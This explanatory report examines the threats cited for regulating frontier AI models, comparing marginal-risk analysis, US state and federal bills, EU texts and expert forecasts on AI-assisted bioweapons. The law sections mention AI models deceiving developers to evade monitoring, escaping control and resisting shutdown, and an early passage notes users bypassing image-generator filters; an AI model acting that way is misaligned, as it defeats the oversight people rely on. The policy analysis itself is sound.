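# The threats cited for regulating large AI models: biological weapons, nuclear knowledge, impersonation and harms to particular communities

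## What a threat model is and which threats are named

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a very broad collection of text, images or other data so that people can use it for many purposes. The same model can draft letters, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021. The most capable foundation models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, are called frontier models, and laws usually identify them by the amount of computing power used to train them.

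Since 2023 lawmakers in several countries have proposed or passed rules for these models, and they have often justified the rules by naming particular dangers. Four of these dangers differ a good deal from one another: help with biological weapons, disclosure of nuclear weapons knowledge, impersonation of real people, and harms that fall on particular communities. Many laws put biological and nuclear weapons into one category, CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

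A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, how, with what help from the AI model, and against which defences. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers write down who might attack a system, and how, before they decide what to protect. "Terrorists may use AI" is too vague to test, but researchers can examine each part of the claim that a person without laboratory training could use a chatbot's guidance to obtain a dangerous pathogen despite suppliers' checks on orders.

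### Hazard, harm, risk and threat

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from. A wet floor in a shop is a hazard because it could hurt someone, and a customer's broken hip is the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so the risk here depends on how likely a customer is to fall and how bad the fall would be. A puddle in a locked storeroom is as much a hazard as one by the entrance, but the risk is far smaller.

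Now suppose that somebody pours oil on the floor on purpose. This is a threat in the security sense, because the person has an aim. He will pick the busiest aisle and wait until the cleaner has gone, so a mopping schedule that prevents most accidents will not stop him. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers the wider term "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" implies an attacker and some AI risks have no clear one. Harms to particular communities often have no clear attacker, so they fit the definition of a threat model less easily than the other dangers do.

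### The four threats

The biological threat is an epidemic that somebody starts deliberately. States have run biological weapons programmes, but the discussion about AI centres on individuals and small groups who want to start an epidemic and lack the training. A model could explain published research to them and help when an experiment fails, which otherwise takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing the work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds such people back.

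The worry about nuclear weapons is that a model might reveal design information that governments keep secret, either because secret documents were in its training data or because it pieces the information together from published physics. This could happen even if the person asking intends no harm. A government or terrorist group that wants a bomb could then use the information, though it would still need the nuclear material, which no model can provide.

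Impersonation is a much more ordinary danger. A caller pretends to be a relative or an official to get money, or somebody circulates a fabricated recording of a candidate just before a vote. The people responsible include professional criminals, political operatives and individuals with a grudge. From a sample of the real person, a model cheaply produces speech, pictures or video in their likeness, and the user needs no special skill. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on AI-assisted fraud as strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the harms as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

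Harms to particular communities can be sudden, as when propagandists use a model to mass-produce hatred of a religious minority. They can also build up slowly, as when a model gives people poorer answers in their own language or repeats a stereotype about their caste. The slow harms can occur without anyone intending them, when a developer trains a model on unbalanced data and other organisations deploy it without checking. Many applications run on the same foundation model, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports the conjecture that this leads to correlated failures, with one flaw appearing in all of them.

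### How the threats entered the debate

Fake images came first. Kapoor and colleagues recount that in the 2010s, face-swapping programs spread online and people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 nude images of women. Concern about text followed in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator in four sizes. OpenAI feared large-scale disinformation, so it released the smallest version first and the largest only in November. It found no evidence of misuse in the meantime, but the episode linked decisions about how to release a model to concerns about who might abuse it.

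Two later releases made that question more pressing because both made model weights widely available. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. After Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users bypassed its filters to make pornography resembling real people. Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers under licence in March 2023, and the weights soon leaked. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain.

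The same two senators led a series of US Senate hearings on AI that year. Blumenthal opened the first, in May, by playing a recording of his cloned voice. In July Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke to the subcommittee about biological weapons. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that named CBRN weapons among the risks. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

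Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a companion article to the Kapoor paper, describes a problem of method in research on the biological threat. In October 2023, MIT researchers studied what a malicious user could learn about pandemic pathogens from an open language model, and their advice to policymakers amounted to a ban on open foundation models. They did not compare this with what the same user could find on the internet. RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI then made the comparison, and neither found that participants with a language model did significantly better than participants with the internet alone.

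### Uplift, marginal risk and the six questions

The MIT study left out uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as a search engine, already make possible. Uplift does not always produce marginal risk. A model may help a swindler write deceptive emails ten times faster, but if the spam filter catches them all, nobody loses more money than before.

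Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 authors, built a framework around marginal risk. They wrote it for open models, meaning models with widely available weights, and for deliberate misuse. It consists of six questions, in this order:

1. What is the threat? The analyst names the misuse, the people who would carry it out, their resources and their method.
2. How large is the risk already, without open foundation models?
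3. Which defences exist already, technical or legal, and how well do they work?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk, given the answers so far?
5. How easily could people build new defences, or strengthen old ones, against the added risk?
6. What does the analysis assume, and where is it uncertain?

A threat model for telephone fraud, for example, can describe a small gang without technical training. The gang takes a clip of a young man's voice from social media, runs it through a voice-cloning program, then rings his grandmother and begs for bail money in his cloned voice.

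The risk already exists, since callers were posing as grandchildren and blaming a bad line for the strange voice long before AI. An analyst would want to know how common such calls are, how often they succeed, and how much the victims lose. Existing defences include the bank's checks on unusual transfers, the laws against fraud, and the grandmother's habit of hanging up and ringing her grandson back. A cloned voice defeats another defence, her ability to hear that the caller is a stranger, but leaves these three in place.

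Some arithmetic helps with the fourth question. Total loss is the number of calls multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss per victim. Suppose (the figures are invented) that gangs make 1,000 calls, 1% succeed, and each victim loses $3,000. The total loss is $30,000. If cloning raises the success rate to 1.5%, the loss becomes $45,000. If cloning also makes calls cheap enough that gangs place 2,000, the loss becomes $90,000, and the marginal loss is $60,000. An experiment that tested only whether listeners fall for cloned voices would capture $15,000 of that. The framework also includes a comparison with closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers. If the gang could have got the same voice from a commercial service, releasing the weights added little to the loss.

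New defences look fairly easy to adopt in this case. A family can agree on a password, and a bank can delay a first payment to an unknown account. Blocking the software is harder, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. The analysis assumes, among other things, that the cloned voice persuades victims who would otherwise have hung up, and that it stays convincing through a live conversation. It also relies on reported losses, although many victims never report theirs.

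### What the framework showed in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues applied the questions to seven kinds of misuse that other writers had linked to open models, using one published study for each. They judged the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies. The table gives their findings on the fourth question, which concerns evidence of added risk.

| Kind of misuse | What the chosen study offered on added risk |
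|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (deceptive emails tailored to the recipient) | No analysis of whether open models help emails past existing filters |
| Cyberattacks with malicious software | No evidence of a contribution to real incidents, and no comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | Evidence that content becomes cheaper to produce, none on whether it works or what distribution costs |
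| Biological weapons | No comparison with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Some discussion, with very little comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Sexual images of real people without their consent | Evidence that open models drove the growth of such services, but no comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | The one study of the seven with a complete analysis |

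The paper notes that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but is not enough by itself to show that open models increased the danger. Nor does a missing measurement mean that the risk is zero. In the companion article, Stanford HAI warns against treating low marginal risk today as proof that none will arise later. The paper also examines two cases. It finds low marginal risk from models that search software for security flaws, where defenders benefit from the same tools. For sexual images of real people, it finds considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences.

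These results come from studies from 2019 to 2023 and apply to the models of that time. Later sections report newer evidence. The complaint about method still applies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models.

The framework covers less than the debate about regulation does. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, as its authors acknowledge, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Its seven kinds of misuse do not include nuclear knowledge, and it does not cover unintended harms that a model does to a community.

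### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the baseline risk without it, so its size depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline first, from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, and only then adds language models to the scenario. This suits fraud, which happens every day, better than deliberate epidemics, which are too rare for their historical frequency to help much.

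*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because percentages can also mislead. For example, a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

A harder problem is whether the baseline should include AI models already on the market. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes marginal risk as a sensible measure in general and easier to estimate than total risk. But some companies now reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that under a "post-AI" baseline, which includes existing models, each new model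 can look safe while the total danger grows.

Suppose a company may release any model that raises the yearly risk of some attack by no more than 10% over what earlier models allow, and ten models in a row each raise it by the full 10%. All ten pass, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it began (1.1 to the tenth power). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline from before modern AI would reveal the increase, so a developer's claim of low marginal risk means little until the developer says which baseline it used.

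## What the laws and bills list as dangers

Lawmakers who regulate frontier models usually define the dangers they have in mind, and these definitions are some evidence of which threats persuaded them. But legislators also trade clauses for votes and copy one another's wording, so a danger can appear in several texts because one drafter included it in the first. The definitions also have practical effects. In California, a large developer must explain how it manages the listed dangers, and a bill before Congress would let the government halt a model because of them.

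### From the executive order to the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. No other danger had its own threshold. Biology seems to have worried the drafters most, although the lower threshold may also reflect the fact that biological models need less computing power to be useful.

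The order also covered fabricated media and discrimination, but in separate sections that gave tasks to federal agencies. Neither was part of its definition of a dual-use model, and most later US texts on frontier models keep the same separation.

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of what people used them for. He agreed with Wiener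 that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, replaces critical harm with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

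- provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Amendments to meet opponents' concerns narrowed the bill, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added exemptions, including one for public information. The law now mainly requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but it prescribes no standard for doing so.

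One of the legislative findings at the start of California's SB 53 lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons appear only in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same sentence without the examples. New York passed an earlier version in 2025, and MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amending legislation in March 2026. The amended act defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does, with the same figures and exclusions.

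Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to the software reseller Carahsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of the dangers "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. But the states differ on what a company must do about these dangers. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the independent audits that California had dropped.

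### The federal drafts and the European texts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft in June 2026, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). The bill adopts most of California's definition, including both figures, but adds cyber weapons to the CBRN list and replaces the words "expert-level assistance" with a different test.

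The bill also attaches much stronger powers to the definition. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, which would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $10 million per day.

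CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises an October 2026 Politico report that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk above the same two figures, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and the developer challenge the order afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

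The European Union started from a much wider idea of danger. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which lists specific systemic risks and helps companies show that they comply with the Act.

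The table sets the texts side by side. The American definitions of property damage generally leave out losses in the value of shares.

| Text | Dangers named | Casualty and damage figures | Exclusions | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | None | None in the definition | Revoked January 2025 |
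| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable grave harms | "Mass casualties", with no number; $500 million for cyberattacks and crimes | Information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; evasion of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | In force since January 2026 |
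| RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | None | Risks not specific to the most capable models | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
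| EU Code of Practice (2025) | CBRN attacks and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | None | None for the named risks | Voluntary, in use |
| FRONTIER Act (US House, 2026) | CBRN and cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; evasion of control | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026), as CNA reports it | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of the developer's control | Same figures, and the risk must be imminent | Not reported | Not introduced |

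### What the repetition of CBRN means

The European Code and every American text except Anthropic's draft list CBRN weapons as a danger. But New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all adopted California's definition, so those four texts together are little more evidence of what persuaded lawmakers than one would be.

Listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together does not show that lawmakers were equally worried about all four. CBRN was a standard category in security policy long before these laws, so a drafter who uses it out of worry about epidemics also includes nuclear weapons. When lawmakers singled out one of the four, they chose biology. The executive order gave biological models their own threshold, and California's findings mention only biological attacks. The texts are therefore good evidence that the biological threat persuaded lawmakers,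 but for the nuclear threat they show only that nobody objected to including it.

Anthropic's draft fits this pattern, since press accounts of it mention biological weapons but not nuclear ones. However, those accounts describe the grounds on which the government could block a model, and they summarize a text that few people have seen. The draft's rules on testing and disclosure could cover a longer list of dangers, so it is too early to conclude that Anthropic considers the nuclear threat unimportant.

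Cyberattacks and loss of control appear as often as CBRN. The reporting rules particularly emphasize loss of control. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer must report loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a report even if nobody is hurt. All four also require a report when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

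### Expert help and help that is not public

California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act use different tests for a model's help with a weapon. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", which is about how good the help is, while the federal bill refers to "assistance that is not publicly available", which is about whether people could get the help elsewhere. Neither text defines its phrase.

In many cases the two tests would give the same result. A model's summary of a textbook falls outside both definitions, because a library could supply the same information. If the model works out why one user's experiment keeps failing, both definitions could cover it, because the help is expert and unavailable elsewhere.

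Laboratory work involves many small practical tips that any lab assistant knows but nobody has bothered to publish, which is partly why tacit knowledge is hard to acquire. California's weapon clause would probably not cover such a tip, because it is hardly expert-level. The federal clause could, if the tip made a material contribution to an attack on the required scale.

A law's wording also affects which evidence matters. A benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of specialists helps show whether its help is expert-level. A trial that gives one group a model and the other only the internet is more relevant to the FRONTIER Act's wording, because it measures what the model adds to public sources. A model could score well on the benchmark but make no difference in the trial, and the results would then support different conclusions under the two laws.

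SB 53 has a separate exclusion for public information, which applies to every danger on its list. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion turns the idea of marginal risk into law. Without it, a developer might have to treat a chatbot as a catastrophic risk because it can repeat an encyclopedia article. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find.

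Because the law refers to sources "other than a foundation model", a developer in California cannot call its model harmless by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives out the same information. Developers therefore cannot use earlier releases to justify increasingly dangerous ones. But if somebody posts a model's output on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the next developer could rely on it.

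The FRONTIER Act contains the same exclusion, but its weapon clause refers simply to assistance that is "not publicly available". Read literally, that phrase could let a developer argue that a rival's free chatbot has already made the assistance public. The exclusion supports the opposite reading, since it disregards what other foundation models provide. Courts and regulators would have to reconcile the two provisions.

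The phrase "substantially similar form" in SB 53 is hard to apply to nuclear knowledge. A model might piece together an unpublished design from published physics, and SB 53 gives no rule for deciding whether the scattered facts are similar enough to the finished design.

### Impersonation and group harms in the American texts

None of the American definitions mentions impersonation. SB 53, the two laws modelled on it and the FRONTIER Act come closest, because they include theft "by false pretense". A swindler who clones a voice commits that crime, but the clause applies only to conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight. It does not cover a gang that chooses its victims and makes the calls itself.

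The $1 billion damage threshold excludes most of the remaining dangers. If a model ran a telephone fraud entirely on its own and took $3,000 from each victim, the fraud would need more than 333,000 victims to pass the threshold, and the law would have to treat all the calls as a single incident. A fabricated recording of a candidate before an election would not qualify either, because a lost election is neither an injury nor property damage.

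Harms to particular communities fit the definitions even less well. A model that gives worse answers to speakers of a minority language injures nobody in the sense the laws require, and the money each person loses is hard to measure. Propaganda against a religious minority could lead to killings on the required scale, but humans would commit the violence, and writing propaganda is not one of the listed routes to a catastrophe.

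American lawmakers mostly deal with these harms through other laws, on fraud, deepfakes and discrimination, so it would be wrong to infer that they think the harms trivial. Illinois, for example, has a Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, which covers digital copies of a person's voice or appearance, and SB 315 takes its definition of artificial intelligence from that act. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, along with state rules for the businesses and people who use AI models.

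Some politicians defend this division. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online, while Congress deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

The division also has a technical reason. Frontier-model laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a useful voice-cloning program needs far less computing power, so a rule for the largest developers would miss much of the software that fraudsters use. This reason applies less to biased answers, because the chatbots and business tools that run on frontier models can spread one model's flaws to millions of people.

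The American definitions include biological weapons but leave out fabricated sexual images of real people, although Kapoor and colleagues found stronger evidence of added risk for the images. This choice is defensible, because an epidemic could kill far more people than any fraud or fabricated image, but it makes the lists a poor guide to which harms are already happening.

### How much more the European texts cover

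The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include all four threats. It covers significant effects on the EU market that result from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must be able to spread on a large scale, but the definition sets no minimum number of victims.

Recital 110, an introductory passage of the Act, cites dangers such as disinformation, lower barriers to CBRN weapons, and harmful bias with risks to "individuals, communities or societies". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. Of the texts in the table, this recital states most clearly that a general-purpose model can endanger a community as such.

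The Code of Practice turns this broad definition into narrower duties for developers. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks for each model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests they consider risks such as discrimination, hateful or false content, and intimate images made without consent, but lets each company decide whether any of these is systemic for its model.

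Harmful manipulation, the listed danger closest to impersonation, is described in the Code as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake. A fake recording of a candidate that circulates among millions of voters could fit, as could an impostor who deceives a minister. A scam call to a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice does not fit, even if thousands of others receive similar calls, because the fraudsters want money from individuals and are not trying to shift the beliefs of a population.

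The same entry covers group harms by mentioning exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as religion or ethnicity. This wording applies more easily to propaganda aimed at members of a minority than to slow harms like stereotypes and poor service in some languages. A developer could acknowledge the slow harms as risks to fundamental rights, or leave them out after concluding that they are not specific to the most capable models.

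The EU therefore covers all four threats in its statute, but its Code gives firm priority to only some of them. Other parts of the AI Act fill some of the gap, with rules on labelling deepfakes and on discrimination in uses such as hiring. This division is closer to the American one than the two definitions would suggest, although American lawmakers spread the rules over many statutes rather than one.

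### Federal legislation after the November 2026 elections

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models. As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

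Democrats will control the next Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed her changes. One change would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

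Trahan's other main change would preserve any state law that protects people better than the federal one. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors aimed that clause at California, New York and Illinois. Trahan released an outline of her revision on November 19, but the full text had not followed ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic, which supported SB 53 in 2025, reportedly wants its own federal bill to override certain state laws, including California's.

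President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and an Associated Press report carried by WFTV describes him as maintaining that AI needs little regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which the Democrats do not have alone. The same report quotes Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, who hopes that the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". The Republicans will be in the minority during any such negotiations.

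Other proposals suggest that the list of dangers may change before it becomes federal law. Crowell & Moring describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, which they define partly by a system's ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to maintain a working off switch. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, has won a seat in the House and proposes federal safety standards with independent verification. Much of this new work concerns loss of control. The FRONTIER Act's definition still includes the biological threat, and impersonation and harms to communities are still left mostly to other laws.

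## Biological weapons: expert judgement and attack scenarios

There is no public record of anyone starting an epidemic with an AI model's help, and researchers cannot stage an attack to see whether it would work. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biology at RAND, makes this point in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from 2026. Scientists can test only parts of the process. Lawmakers have therefore relied heavily on the judgement of biologists, security specialists and the AI companies' own staff.

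### The stages of an attack

A biological attack has five broad stages: forming the intention, planning the attack, acquiring the materials, producing the pathogen and releasing it. Warnings about language models usually take the intention as given and focus on planning and production. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) says that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, might help a planner by combining many sources, explaining them at the reader's level, and bringing up factors that a beginner would not have known to ask about. The paper leaves open whether the chatbots of 2023 taught better than a search engine. At the production stage, the claim is that a model can also help work out why an experiment has failed.

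*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, a critical article from the US think tank ITIF, notes that some early warnings also covered acquisition and release. But a supplier can refuse an order no matter how much the customer knows.

An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a determined amateur has a 50% chance of planning the attack properly, a 20% chance of acquiring what he needs, a 2% chance of producing the pathogen and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. His overall chance is 0.1%. A model that made his planning perfect would only double that, while one that raised his chance of producing the pathogen from 2% to 20% would multiply it by ten. This is why much of the argument among experts is about production.

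GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also focuses on pathogen production. It uses test results, historical cases and expert estimates to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. In its main scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

### Novices and experts

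A model can "raise the floor" by letting novices do what only trained people could do before. It can also "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do something worse than anyone could before. Writers on the subject mostly associate language models with raising the floor. They associate raising the ceiling with biological design tools, which are AI programs that specialists use to design biological molecules or predict their properties.

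The two dangers call for different rules. After an expert workshop, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) called them "risk from diffusion" and "risk from amplification". It concluded that together they complicate the uniform approach governments have usually taken to weapons of mass destruction. Biden's 2023 executive order addressed both through its clause on non-experts and its lower threshold for biological models.

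AI companies make a similar distinction in their safety policies. As *AI and biological risk* explains, OpenAI's "High" threshold and Anthropic's "CBRN-3" apply to a model that substantially helps novices, such as people with an undergraduate science background, make or obtain dangerous weapons. OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "CBRN-4" apply to a model that helps experts develop new threats.

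According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an international group of experts who met in London in April 2026 said that improvements in AI at tasks such as pathogen design were reducing the expertise needed for misuse. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), argues that capabilities once confined to state programmes are becoming available to new actors. If these warnings are right, an advance that first helps experts may later help novices.

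### Amodei's forecast of July 2023

The best-known expert warning came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who testified to a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) groups the dangers of AI by how soon they might occur. It describes bias and misinformation as already present, large-scale misuse of biology as possibly two or three years away, and loss of control over very capable systems as further off. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term dangers.

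Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity specialists. They examined whether AI models could supply the knowledge needed for steps where it can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could do so for some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", unless developers and governments put suitable safeguards in place. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He was also concerned about large-scale misuse in cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry, but Anthropic's study covered only biology, and he suspected that similar misuse might be possible in the other fields.

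He asked for tighter control of chips and trained models, mandatory safety tests before release, and public funding for research into testing methods. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially. He said Anthropic built such systems because the benefits would be great, adversaries would otherwise take the lead, and the best protections often depend on powerful AI.

The period Amodei named ended between July 2025 and July 2026. He had not claimed that the models of 2023 were already dangerous, so studies of those models and their close successors could not refute his forecast, although the early evidence seemed to go against it. ITIF's 2024 article cites the RAND and OpenAI comparisons with the internet as signs of an "about-face" by the experts. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* judged the existing research immature and often speculative.

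The companies then became more worried about their own models. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI said its models were approaching its "High" threshold. In May Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 after an internal trial in which people performed 2.53 times as well with the model's help. But a much larger laboratory trial, with models from the summer of 2025, found no significant benefit to novices, even though the organisers had removed the biological safeguards from some of the models.

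Amodei was therefore right about the direction. By the start of his window, however, nobody had publicly shown that a model could supply "all the missing pieces". The trial is weaker evidence about the end of the window, because models improved a good deal in the following year. The absence of an attack proves little about whether he was right, since his forecast assumed that safeguards would be missing and the leading companies added some. Anthropic's Fable model, for example, passes most questions on biology and chemistry to an older model that the company considers safer.

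### The joint letter of June 2026

Three years after the hearing, Amodei signed a public letter to legislators that described the evidence much more cautiously. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and dozens of scientists, security specialists and business people joined him in the letter of June 4, 2026. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". The signatories were more confident about the trend, and saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode.

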